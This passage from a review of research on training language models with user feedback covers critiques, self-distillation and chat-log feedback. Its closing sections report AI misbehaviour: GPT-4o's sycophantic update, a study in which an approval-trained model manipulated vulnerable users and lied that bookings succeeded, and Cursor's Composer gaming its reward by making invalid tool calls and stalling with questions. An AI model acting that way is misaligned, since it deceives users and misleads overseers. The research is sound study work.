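| Revisions after "incorrect" | 44.6% | 66.0% |
| Revisions after "incorrect" and the right answer | 45.3% | 66.3% |
| Revisions after a step-by-step critique | 47.1% | 68.3% |

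Feedback consisting only of the sentence "The generated solution is incorrect" produced over 40 percent of the improvement over reward-only training. That sentence contains the same information as the reward, so the benefit probably came from giving the model another chance at problems it had failed. Step-by-step critiques written by GPT-4o added about two more points.

For Qwen2.5-7B, more than four fifths of the 4.4-point gain from full critiques comes from two small tests, AMC 2023, which has 40 problems, and AIME 2024, which has 30. How a model trains on a revision can matter as much as having one. When Zhang and colleagues added the parts of their method one at a time, training on a randomly chosen revision added only 0.6 points, choosing better revisions added another 0.7, and giving extra weight to unlikely words added another 3.1.

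The critic didn't have to be stronger than the learner. Qwen3-8B averaged 68.1 percent with its own critiques of its attempts, almost the same as with GPT-4o's. Longer critiques didn't help. Qwen2.5-7B scored 47.1 percent with critiques of about 680 tokens and 46.0 percent with critiques three times as long, perhaps because the important part was harder to find.

The accuracy of the critiques did matter, because training became unstable and performance fell when the researchers swapped "correct" and "incorrect" in them. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 survey, warns that a model trained to follow critiques may learn to follow wrong ones too.

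### Training on comments without turning them into numbers

Song's and Zhang's methods still rely on a numerical reward. Luo and colleagues tried to do without one by training a *feedback-conditional policy*, a model that receives a comment before it writes the answer. During training, the model sees a request and a comment on an existing answer, and learns to produce that answer. Bad answers are useful too, because the model learns what kind of answer receives a comment like "incoherent and incomplete". After training, the developer puts a favourable comment in the prompt, and the model writes an answer that would deserve it.

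In an ideal version of this training, the probability of an answer becomes proportional to

(probability that the original model writes the answer) × (probability that the answer receives this comment).

Suppose the assistant uses the order date in 80 percent of its answers and the delivery date in 20 percent. The manager misses the mistake in 10 percent of the order-date answers and praises them, and also praises 90 percent of the delivery-date answers. Praised order-date answers are then 8 percent of all answers and praised delivery-date answers are 18 percent, so an assistant prompted with praise would use the delivery date 69 percent of the time (18/26).

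The remaining 31 percent shows why one round of training isn't enough. In a second stage, the model repeatedly writes answers with praise in its prompt, a critic comments on those answers, and the model trains on the new pairs of answers and comments. It gradually learns which of its answers don't deserve the praise.

GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, simulated the feedback by writing a comment and a score for each answer. Luo and colleagues could therefore train one model on the comments and another on the scores. The table gives the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B.

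| Training | Mathematics (five tests) | General reasoning (three tests) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 38.7% |
| Comments, first stage only | 28.8% | 43.5% |
| Comments, both stages | 38.7% | 47.8% |
| Scores, with GRPO | 38.4% | 43.9% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers, then GRPO | 37.1% | 47.5% |

Training on comments matched the best use of scores but didn't clearly beat it. This is one of the fairest comparisons between words and numbers, because the same critic supplied both, and it suggests that extra detail in comments doesn't automatically produce a better model. The comment-based method still relied partly on numbers, since Luo and colleagues used correctness labels to choose the first-stage examples and GPT-5-nano's scores to decide which comments counted as favourable.

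The model learned what the comments meant. It got 68.5 percent of MATH500 right with praise in its prompt and 17.1 percent with harsh criticism. But praise for brevity made its answers shorter and shorter. The model trained on answers praised for being concise, so its next answers were shorter and received more of the same praise. Luo and colleagues had to remove comments about length. A user who praises short answers could cause the same problem.

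A reward model can learn from comments alone. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a weaker grader learned as much from an expert model's written feedback alone as from the same feedback with the expert's deliberations and numerical scores. Training closed about 80 percent of the performance gap in both cases. If that holds for human experts, they could write comments without choosing a score.

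### Turning a comment into a signal for each word

Self-distillation can also work on individual words instead of whole revisions. The model writes an answer, and then a copy of it, called the teacher, reads a critique and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token. For each token in the answer,

advantage = log(probability with the critique) − log(probability without it).

If the assistant gave the order-date column a 60 percent probability and the manager's comment reduces this to 5 percent, that token gets an advantage of about −2.5. The correct table name is just as likely with or without the comment, so its advantage is close to zero. Unlike a thumbs down, the comment lets training change the date column without changing the rest of the query.

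*The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026) compared different kinds of feedback for this method by training a model with 1.7 billion weights on 282 mathematics problems. Average accuracy was 19.7 percent with a right/wrong reward, 30.6 percent when the teacher saw a reference solution, and 35.8 percent when it saw step-by-step feedback from a larger model. The reference solution was less effective than step-by-step feedback because it differed in wording and approach from the learner's answer, so it lowered the probability of many good steps.

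The gap between 30.6 and 35.8 percent is uncertain because there were only 30 test problems and the researchers picked each method's best result from several points in training. The critic had also read the reference solution, and its feedback was really a correction, since it copied the learner's correct steps word for word and rewrote the wrong ones. When the critic only labelled a step correct without copying it, training tended to make that step less likely. People rarely copy out the parts of an answer they like, so ordinary comments may not work as well with this method.

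Maniparambil and colleagues examined the same problem by locating the errors in wrong attempts and measuring how strongly the teacher reacted there. A teacher given the reference solution hardly reacted more at the errors than elsewhere, and its average reaction over a whole attempt didn't reliably separate right attempts from wrong ones. When given a critique by GPT-5.2, the teacher reacted clearly at the errors and lowered the probability of the faulty text. GPT-5.2 had been given the same reference solution, so its critique added no outside answer, but it had already found the mistake.

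Finding the error was the hard part. GPT-5.2 located a known error to within five sentences in 57 to 67 percent of wrong attempts, depending on the task. The learner, which had 1.7 billion weights, did so in only 18 to 21 percent of its own attempts, even when given the reference solution, and its critiques produced a much weaker signal. Self-criticism worked better for a model with 32 billion weights, which may help explain why it worked for Zhang and colleagues' larger learner.

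*Inductive Feedback for Mixed-Policy Distillation* (2026) also splits the work between a judge, which reasons about the attempt, and a teacher, which converts the judge's feedback into a signal for each token. However, the teacher can make poor use of that feedback. *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that standard self-distillation never directly trains the teacher to use feedback better, and the revision experiments in the previous section showed that models often fail to act on good comments.

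More detailed feedback may bring only a small gain. In *Rethinking Reward Supervision*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. On science questions, this method beat GRPO by an average of 1.0 point and self-distillation from reference solutions by 0.9.

### When the label is free and exact

Most of these experiments use mathematics or logic puzzles, where a program can check the final answer, as it can in programming tasks with reliable tests. These labels take almost no effort to produce and are nearly always right, so a developer has no reason to ask users for them. Labels from people are much less reliable, as the robot-arm study showed, so critiques might have a larger advantage over a user's thumbs down than over an automatic check.

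But critiques might also work less well without the checker. Song's and Zhang's methods use the reward to decide which revisions are worth learning from, so their results show only that critiques can add to exact labels, not replace them. No program can check whether the purchasing manager's list matches what the manager meant. Unless the manager also judged the revised list, these methods would need a reward model to judge it, and that model's mistakes would affect the training. The LitBench result is closer to this situation, but an LLM judge did the scoring, so the learner may have learned partly to suit that judge.

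### What a simulated critic leaves out

A model can write far more feedback than people can. Song and colleagues' settings allow up to 256 critiques per training step, and their Shortest Path run lasted at least 616 steps, enough for over 150,000 critiques. Writing that many would take people about 8,000 hours at the three minutes per comment that Scheurer and colleagues' annotators needed. The simulated critic's comments also stay equally careful throughout, whereas people's comments on video descriptions became much worse within half an hour.

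The critics also know different things from users. Many are much larger than the learner or have read a reference solution, and they can explain a mistake step by step. The manager may know only that a supplier is missing. Luo and colleagues tried to account for this by having GPT-5-nano write some comments in the style of an ordinary user, such as "I'm not completely sure about the logic". With these comments in training, average accuracy on mathematics was 32.8 percent instead of 35.3 percent, still well above the 27.0 percent before training. However, GPT-5-nano wrote each user-style comment in the same response as a professional review of the same answer. The experiment therefore tested vaguer wording, but not the misunderstandings of a user who couldn't have written the review.

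Most importantly, a simulated critic has no preferences of its own. This hardly matters in mathematics, where everyone wants the same answer, but real users want different things, change their minds, and sometimes complain about an answer that did exactly what they asked. Researchers can write preferences for a model to act out, but they then have to decide in advance what the user wants. For example, a simulated manager would object to the order date only if someone had already specified that "late in March" refers to the delivery date.

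## Records of real users

Most people in the experiments so far were paid or recruited, and many of the "users" were models. Records from deployed products show how much feedback people give without being paid.

### How often people press a button

The clearest figures come from a coding assistant that Google built for its own developers. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) examined nine weeks of its logs for 372 fairly regular users. These developers sent about 36,000 messages and rated about 200 answers, or 0.6 percent, with a thumbs up or down. About 2 percent of conversations included at least one rating.

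Other tools have similar feedback rates. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) describes a public website where a model comments on research papers. Users voted on 2.5 percent of the model's 27,587 comments. According to *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026), users of the research assistant Asta gave a thumbs up or down to less than 2 percent of its reports. BlenderBot 3 has the highest rate among these products, at 5 to 6 percent. Vendors often quote 1 to 3 percent of interactions, which is about right, but the figure depends on whether they count answers or conversations.

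For ChatGPT, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, note that the number of people who give feedback is not public.

People press buttons more often when doing so helps them. On the paper-review site, users marked 4.9 percent of comments as resolved, about twice as many as they voted on. Asta's users clicked a link in at least 15 percent of one tool's reports. But these actions are harder to interpret than votes. The review site's users resolved 41 percent of the comments they had voted down and 24 percent of those they had voted up, so "resolved" sometimes meant they disagreed with a comment and wanted it out of the way.

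### Who gives feedback, and about what

Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. Of these, 76 percent had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down and 29 percent had written a comment. The researchers deliberately looked for people who had given feedback, so these figures are not participation rates. Daily users were more likely than others to click a thumb, and people who had used AI tools before ChatGPT were more likely to write comments. People who wrote comments mostly wanted to contribute to AI development, discuss their own use of the system or report a fault. Social and ethical concerns were the least common motive. About a third of the 78 people who had given no feedback hadn't known that they could.

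The design of the buttons also affects what people report. For *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) inspected 40 products and found that 32 collected feedback, usually with thumbs. They then asked 13 eBay users to try a prototype while imagining that something had gone wrong. Participants readily chose thumbs down for an unhelpful answer, but some who had to report a harmful answer or a technical fault looked elsewhere because they thought the thumbs were only for voting. Participants also disagreed about whether a thumb applied to the text on the screen or to the whole feature. A developer may therefore not know which output a thumbs down refers to or what was wrong with it.

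Most participants liked having both a list of common problems and a text box. Several thought the company could use the list to sort complaints and the text to understand them. But small changes in wording mattered. When the box was labeled "Do you have any other feedback?", some participants thought it was only for problems missing from the list.

### What two early deployments learned from buttons

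Rare feedback can still be useful if it is reliable. *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) investigated why star ratings from eBay, the online shop mentioned in an earlier section, failed to improve a translation model.

Shoppers could compare a translated product title with the original and give it one to five stars. Half of the titles got five stars. When three bilingual experts rated 1,000 of the titles again, their ratings had almost no correlation with the shoppers' (−0.05). The experts also agreed poorly with one another, so the titles were hard to judge, even for experts. The shoppers may also have been rating the product, its picture or their purchase rather than the translation.

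When the researchers used the star ratings as rewards, the model's BLEU score was 28.2, the same as with randomised ratings and no better than the starting score of 28.4. Fine-tuning on only the five-star translations raised the score to 34.4, but fine-tuning on a random selection of the same size raised it to 34.2. Almost all of the improvement therefore came from training on product titles rather than from the ratings.

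Shoppers' searches were more useful, even though shoppers typed them to find products and didn't intend them as feedback. When someone searched in Spanish and clicked on a translated title, the researchers rewarded the model for using the shopper's search words in the title. This raised a measure of how well titles matched searches to 68 percent, compared with 63 percent for training on the same kind of data without that reward.

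Iyer, Konstas and colleagues (2017), in *Learning a Neural Semantic Parser from User Feedback*, had more success with buttons. Their live system turned questions about academic papers into database queries. After each answer, users chose from five options: correct, wrong types (such as mistaking an author for a conference), incomplete result, wrong result, or can't tell. The researchers added approved queries to the training data and paid a programmer to write correct versions of the rest. Users therefore only had to show which queries needed an expert, without explaining the errors.

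The researchers ran three rounds, with ten new users in each and retraining in between. The share of queries that users judged correct rose from 25 percent to 53.7 and then 63.5 percent. These figures include queries marked "incomplete result", which meant the query was right but the database lacked some of the data. The users were recruited graduate students, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary users would have given feedback.

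In the last round, users rejected 6.1 percent of the correct queries and approved 6.3 percent of the wrong ones. But 22.3 percent of all queries failed to run, which made them easy to reject. If users rejected all of those, they approved about one in six of the wrong queries that returned a result. This estimate is based on only a few cases, but it is consistent with the purchasing manager's problem, where a wrong list of suppliers looks much like a correct one.

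### Feedback in ordinary messages

Users also give feedback by replying to the model. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) sorts such replies into five categories. One author read the first 300 multi-turn conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, excluded offensive or non-English ones, and found 101 pieces of feedback in the remaining 223.

| Category | Example, for the list of late suppliers | Cases |
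|---|---|---|
| Repeats or rephrases the request | "Which suppliers delivered late in March?" | 37 |
| Asks for clarification | "Are you sure that's all of them?" | 24 |
| Points out an error and how to fix it | "No, I meant the delivery date" | 18 |
| Points out an error only | "That's wrong" | 13 |
| Praises the answer | "Great, thanks" | 9 |

About 35 percent of the 223 conversations contained feedback, far above the rates at which users click feedback buttons. But users clearly told the model what to change in only 18 of the 101 cases of feedback.

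The totals depend on what counts as feedback. Liu and colleagues, who doubt that such comments help models revise their answers, relabelled a set of these conversations and found 227 instances of feedback, compared with 107 in the earlier labels. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to sort the messages in WildChat. Excluding the first message of each conversation, about 36 percent repeated a request and added some feedback, 55 percent were new requests, 7 percent repeated a request without adding anything, and 2 percent were praise. After the fifth turn, 83 percent repeated a request with feedback, perhaps because people who had got what they wanted had already left.

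Nam and colleagues counted only messages that expressed a positive or negative feeling, which made up about 8 percent of developers' messages. This share is much lower, partly because many corrections, such as "Use the delivery date", are neutral in tone. Messages that expressed a feeling were still 13 times as common as thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings.

Button ratings and written messages can also give opposite impressions of a product. On the paper-review site, thumbs up outnumbered thumbs down by 407 to 283, and eBay's shoppers gave generous star ratings. But in Google's logs, negative messages outnumbered positive ones by about seven to one. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that users write more negative messages because correcting the model may get them a better answer, while thanking it has no practical benefit.

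### Finding the feedback automatically

A million conversations were too many to read, so Don-Yehiya and colleagues used Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight model from 2023, to find and categorize the feedback. On the conversations the researchers had labelled by hand, the model marked 134 passages as feedback, and 58 of them matched the researchers' labels. Its precision (the share of marked passages that were right) was 43 percent, and it found a little over half of the 101 passages the researchers had labelled as feedback. It got both the passage and its category right in only 38 cases.

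Some of Mixtral's mistakes were debatable. One user asked how the model worked, received a general description, and then asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" Mixtral marked this as a request for clarification, but the researchers counted it as a new question. A current model would probably do better overall, but people disagree about such cases too.

The method extracted about 174,000 pieces of feedback from 334,319 conversations, with about 15 negative examples for each positive one. The researchers fine-tuned three small models on about 8,400 answers that users had praised. A human judge preferred the new versions to the originals 69 to 81.5 percent of the time, depending on the model.

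Most of this gain didn't depend on the praise. The original models had not been trained on conversations, so almost any decent chat data would have helped. When the researchers fine-tuned the largest model on randomly chosen chats, GPT-4 preferred it to the original 75 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for the version trained on praised answers. Further training that included users' complaints raised this to 79 percent. That step used the complaints only as negative labels, so the experiment didn't test whether their wording was useful.

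### Learning from the user's next message

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the wording of users' replies directly. They apply the word-by-word form of self-distillation from the previous section, with the user's ordinary reply in place of a critique. Suppose a model opens an email with "Hey", and the user replies, "Rewrite in a formal, professional tone". The training program adds the reply to the original prompt, with a note that it is a future message that should guide the answer. The model then recalculates the probability of each token in its first email, without writing a new one. If the probability of "Hey" falls from 30 percent to 3 percent, training makes the model less likely to open its next work email that way.

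Nobody has to decide beforehand whether a user's follow-up message is feedback. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for an email and then asks, "What is 27*4?" That question hardly changes the probabilities of the words in the email, so the model learns almost nothing from the exchange.

The researchers also prove that, under idealised assumptions about users and the model, the changes in each token's log probability, summed over a whole answer, equal the user's hidden reward for that answer minus a correction term. Training on these changes would then make the model better at giving that user what they want. The proof doesn't cover users who complain about the wrong thing.

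To test the method, the researchers used 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback and 14,000 random conversations from WildChat. WildFeedback is a part of WildChat that other researchers had selected because users showed dissatisfaction or asked for changes. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the answers in both sets, so the model in training scored text from other models. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, in percent.

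| Test | Before training | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Arena-Hard v2 (mathematics and coding) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard v2 (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The selected conversations produced small but consistent gains. Random conversations helped less and slightly lowered the score for mathematics and coding. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on mathematics and coding.

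Ordinary fine-tuning on the logged answers cut Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9 percent, so copying those answers can't explain the gains. But none of the main experiments replaced the user's message with a simple "good" or "bad", so they don't show how much the details in users' messages contributed.

### Adapting to one user

Kleine Buening and colleagues also used simulated users to test whether the method could adapt a model to one person's taste. One simulated user preferred short, casual summaries that a beginner could follow, and replied to each summary based on that preference. After 50 replies, the trained Qwen3-4B beat its original version more than 85 percent of the time, and after 200 replies, more than 95 percent. It did at least as well as a model whose prompt fully described the user's taste.

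In another run, the user's preferences switched to their opposites after 250 replies, and the model soon adapted to the new preferences. A third run introduced three compatible preferences one after another, with 500 replies for each, and the model kept the earlier ones as it learned the later ones.

These results show that the method can work with very consistent users. But in the summary task, Qwen3-8B both played the user and judged the results, and it always had a relevant reply. A real manager might take months to send 50 useful comments, and might want a short answer on Monday and a detailed one on Tuesday.

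### Rewriting answers or scoring them

Jin and colleagues compared two ways of learning from WildChat. In both, a language model first summarised each user's past conversations as a persona, a short description of the user's preferences. Among 5,000 users, 60 percent seemed to prefer expert-level answers and 24 percent beginner-level ones.

In *user-guided rewrites*, the model revises an answer using the user's next message. Training then makes the revision more likely and the original less likely, given the request and the persona. In *user-based rewards*, the model writes 64 answers to a request, a reward model scores them using the persona, and training favours the highest-scoring answer over the lowest-scoring one. This method doesn't need a next message. Neither method uses thumbs-up or thumbs-down votes or ratings from WildChat's users.

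The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each method. For the first results column, OpenAI's o3 judged whether the user would prefer the model's answers or ChatGPT's original ones, based on that user's earlier conversations. AlpacaEval doesn't involve particular users.

| Training | Preferred to ChatGPT's answer | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 20.9% |
| Rewrites without the user's message | 46.3% | 34.7% |
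| User-guided rewrites | 52.0% | 35.2% |
| Scores that ignore the persona | 47.9% | 77.0% |
| Scores that use the persona | 51.3% | 77.9% |

The two main methods did about equally well for WildChat's users, but the reward-based method did far better on AlpacaEval. It had 64 answers to choose from and used a reward model that other researchers had already trained. Personas added only 0.9 points on AlpacaEval, so most of the method's success there came from the reward model rather than from WildChat's users.

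The second and third rows best show what users' comments added. Rewriting answers with the comments raised the preference rate by 19.5 points, compared with 13.8 points without them. The comments therefore added 5.7 points, but only half a point on AlpacaEval. Their effect might have been larger if they had matched the answers better. To avoid training on ChatGPT's output, the researchers had replaced its answers with new ones by Llama, so some complaints were probably about faults the new answers didn't have.

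The rewrites also needed strict filtering. The researchers used reward models to discard poor examples, including rewrites that scored lower than the original. In the test based on WildChat's users, the method gained 23.4 points with this filter and 2.5 points without it. Users' messages included harmful requests and feedback that contradicted what they had asked for earlier. Training on feedback from 1,268 users also gave better results than training on the same amount from ten.

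To check o3's judgments, ten people also compared answers, and they preferred the trained models to the untrained one 73 to 74 percent of the time. They hadn't made the original requests, so, like o3, they had to guess what the users wanted.

Jin and colleagues found no public records of real users correcting complex reasoning, so they simulated such users. The simulated users only said which step of a mathematical solution was wrong, which they could also have shown by clicking a button for that step. Training on rewrites based on these comments raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5 to 31.8 percent.

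### What the logs leave out

Logs contain little information about users who say nothing. Don-Yehiya and colleagues cite a sample of 100 conversations with the self-feeding chatbot from 2019, in which annotators found 48 errors but only 11 pieces of feedback. Most errors therefore drew no feedback that the annotators counted. About a third of the conversations in Google's logs ended after the developer's first message, leaving no record of whether the answer had helped.

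Even when users do reply, their message may not be about the quality of the answer. If the manager writes, "Now only show the suppliers in Germany", the first list may have been perfect. A system that treats every change of request as a complaint would learn to avoid good answers. Similarly, Nam and colleagues' system often classified pasted error messages as angry, so the researchers had to separate what developers had written from what they had copied.

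Logs also lack a comparison group. They usually contain one answer to each request and the reactions of the people who chose to react. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of conversations with Claude, therefore uses thumbs to follow trends over time, but advises against comparing the rates with those for ordinary conversations. (The next section covers a case in which thumbs helped to make ChatGPT too flattering.)

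None of these studies randomly assigned users to different kinds of feedback and compared the models trained on each. To find out which kind improves a model more, a company could randomly give some users only thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and others a text box, train a separate model on each group's feedback, and test both models on new users.

Collecting more data about users would answer some of these questions but reduce their privacy. People who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button have at least chosen to send the developer something, whereas a manager who types "I meant the delivery date" may only want the right list. Kleine Buening and colleagues write that training on such messages requires transparency, consent and governance. Frik and colleagues found that some products showed a privacy notice next to the feedback form on their website but not in their mobile version. The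 developers of the paper-review site recorded nothing about users except their feedback, so they can only guess that the people who voted were mostly researchers.

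## Cases where learning from feedback went wrong

Feedback from real users can make a model worse. A well-documented case is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. This tendency to please users, even when they need accurate answers or honest criticism, is called sycophancy.

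### What OpenAI changed and what its tests missed

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI considers this signal useful because a thumbs down usually means something went wrong, but acknowledges that users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Together with other changes, the new reward weakened the influence of the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

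Suppose the primary reward gives an honest answer 0.9 and a flattering one 0.7, while the thumbs reward gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs reward makes up 20 percent of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 0.82 to 0.74. At 40 percent, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.78 to 0.74, even though neither reward has changed.

The update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they caused the problem. Its account doesn't include a test of the same update without the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery came from that reward.

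OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good before the launch, as did an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new model. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the release process had no evaluation for sycophancy, and OpenAI decided to trust the users' reactions. Its A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other measures. If users tend to approve of flattery, such a test will make a flattering model look better, so it was unlikely to catch the problem.

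The rollout finished on a Friday. By Sunday night OpenAI had changed the model's system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process, committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good, and promised to give more weight to hands-on testing. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down given seconds after an answer is a poor measure of long-term satisfaction. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

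The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarises a New York Times investigation that found nearly 50 mental health crises during ChatGPT conversations, including nine hospitalisations and three deaths. The article attributes the cases to OpenAI's general pursuit of engagement, so they aren't evidence about the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

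### How much approval favours agreement

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested whether people give lower ratings to a model that keeps its answer when they disagree. They gave GPT-5.4-mini several sets of instructions. The "objective" version was told to put accuracy before agreement, a strongly sycophantic version was told to do the reverse, and a baseline had no special instructions. When a user repeatedly pushed for wrong answers to factual questions, the objective version ended up right 81.9 percent of the time, the baseline 59.6 percent and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7 percent. Without that pressure, the versions did about equally well on a general knowledge test.

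In a separate experiment, 200 people each discussed policy questions with one version. People rated their satisfaction with the objective version at 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the baseline, and also trusted it less. The sycophantic versions did not score significantly higher than the baseline.

Naveed and Fain couldn't tell from the ratings whether people disliked the objective version's disagreement or its tone, because the instructions had changed both. They also measured accuracy and approval on different tasks, so the study doesn't show that people knowingly prefer wrong answers.

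Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked for the same bias in three large collections of choices between pairs of answers. They measured it as the share of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable answer minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one. The difference was only 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points, and was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. But for mistaken moral claims, it was 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote on models' answers. For the same kind of claim, people in a collection designed to capture diverse values from five countries slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. How strongly people favour flattery therefore depends on who they are and what the researchers ask them to judge.

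Models can be sycophantic before they are trained on feedback. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models after each stage of training. Models that had only learned to imitate example answers already had at least 92 percent of the sycophancy score they would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. However, these models learned from published datasets, not from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings by a product's own users. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) finds that whether the reward favours agreement predicts whether preference training raises or lowers sycophancy, which would explain why its effect differs between models.

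### Manipulation aimed at a few users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what could happen if a developer trained a model much harder on approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training. In each round, it talked to simulated users, who gave thumbs up or down, and the researchers then trained it to produce more of what users had approved. There were four settings:

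- **Therapy:** users wanted support for harmful habits and approved if they got it.
- **Bookings:** a booking tool failed, but users couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it.
- **Advice:** users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and those who did enjoyed it at first.
- **Politics:** users liked answers that agreed with their views.

Within a few rounds, the model began to encourage harmful habits, claim that failed bookings had succeeded, leave out the risks of harmful choices and agree with extreme political views.

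The researchers then changed the therapy setting so that most users approved of good advice. Even when only 2 percent of users approved of harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users from their background information and gave harmful answers only to them. A developer reading 100 random conversations would have a 13 percent chance of seeing none from this group. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original.

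Safeguards helped only partly. Adding safety examples, up to 75 percent of the training data, did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training often reduced the harm, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about bookings and began talking users out of making them, which is harder to detect. Reading the model's written reasoning would also have been a poor way to detect harm, because the model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

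No real people took part, and the researchers, who call the advice setting unrealistic, designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour. The experiment is good evidence that a model trained on approval can learn to find and exploit vulnerable users if they exist, but it doesn't show how common such users are. It also doesn't show that written comments would be safer than thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A user who welcomes harmful encouragement could write a grateful comment, and a model trained to earn gratitude would have the same incentive to give that encouragement, although someone reading the comment could see what the user was grateful for.

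### Fewer complaints without better work

Cursor's live training of Composer, described in the first section, went wrong in a milder way. Jackson and colleagues at first discarded examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as one that reads files. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it would probably fail, because this avoided a penalty. They fixed the problem by counting invalid requests as failures.

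Part of Composer's reward also depended on the code it edited. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward discouraged it from asking indefinitely. The team noticed the problem by monitoring how often Composer edited code, and changed the reward.

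In a test of Composer 1.5, the same training reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13 percent. That figure needs a second measure to support it, because a model that does less also gives users less to complain about. Cursor also reported that Composer's edits were 2.28 percent more likely to stay in the code.

### Comments applied too broadly

A user's comment identifies the fault but may not make clear where the correction applies. *RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss". A model that overgeneralises would also drop emojis from messages to friends.

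Their remedy, C3PO, uses GPT-4 to work out where a comment applies:

1. GPT-4 writes requests to which the comment applies, and near misses that only look relevant. For a comment asking for code without explanations in answers to Python questions, one near miss is "Is Python or Julia more popular for NLP?" (NLP is language processing).
2. The researchers add unrelated requests from an existing dataset.
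3. The model answers all the requests as usual, then uses the comment to revise its answers to the relevant ones.
4. Training makes the model prefer the revisions on relevant requests and keep its original answers on the others.

The last step minimises

preference loss on relevant requests + λ₁ × imitation loss on unrelated requests + λ₂ × imitation loss on near misses,

where the two λs set how strongly training protects the old behaviour.

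The researchers tested this with Mistral-7B and 100 comments, half written by them and half by GPT-4. The "Followed" column shows how much better the model followed the comment on relevant requests (maximum 1). The "Spillover" column shows how much its answers to other requests changed (ideally 0).

| Method | Followed | Spillover |
|---|---|---|
| Comment in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Comment in the prompt, with reasoning about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 |
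| Fine-tuning on revised answers | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Preference training on relevant requests only | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

C3PO cut spillover by about 70 percent compared with putting the comment in the prompt, but the model followed the comment somewhat less. Examples where nothing should change helped limit spillover, which was more than three times as high with preference training that lacked them. In a small test, the researchers combined the weight changes from two separately learned comments with almost no loss.

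Current models should be better at judging whether a comment in their prompt applies. The test comments were also clearer than many real ones, because the researchers designed each to apply only in certain contexts. When a comment doesn't say when it applies, a system has to separate lasting requirements from occasional preferences, as the later method by Li and colleagues does.

With labels, the developer has to guess even more, because they must infer the fault as well as its scope. This suggests that labels would cause more spillover, but that is only an inference, since Stephan and colleagues didn't compare comments with labels.

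### Wrong comments that sound convincing

Written comments give users room to argue persuasively for a wrong answer. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) summarises experiments by Kim and Khashabi (2025) in which models were more likely to give in to a user who offered detailed reasoning, even if its conclusion was false. Casual feedback swayed the models more than formal critiques did, even when the casual feedback included no justification. This is a problem for naturally occurring feedback, which is mostly casual.

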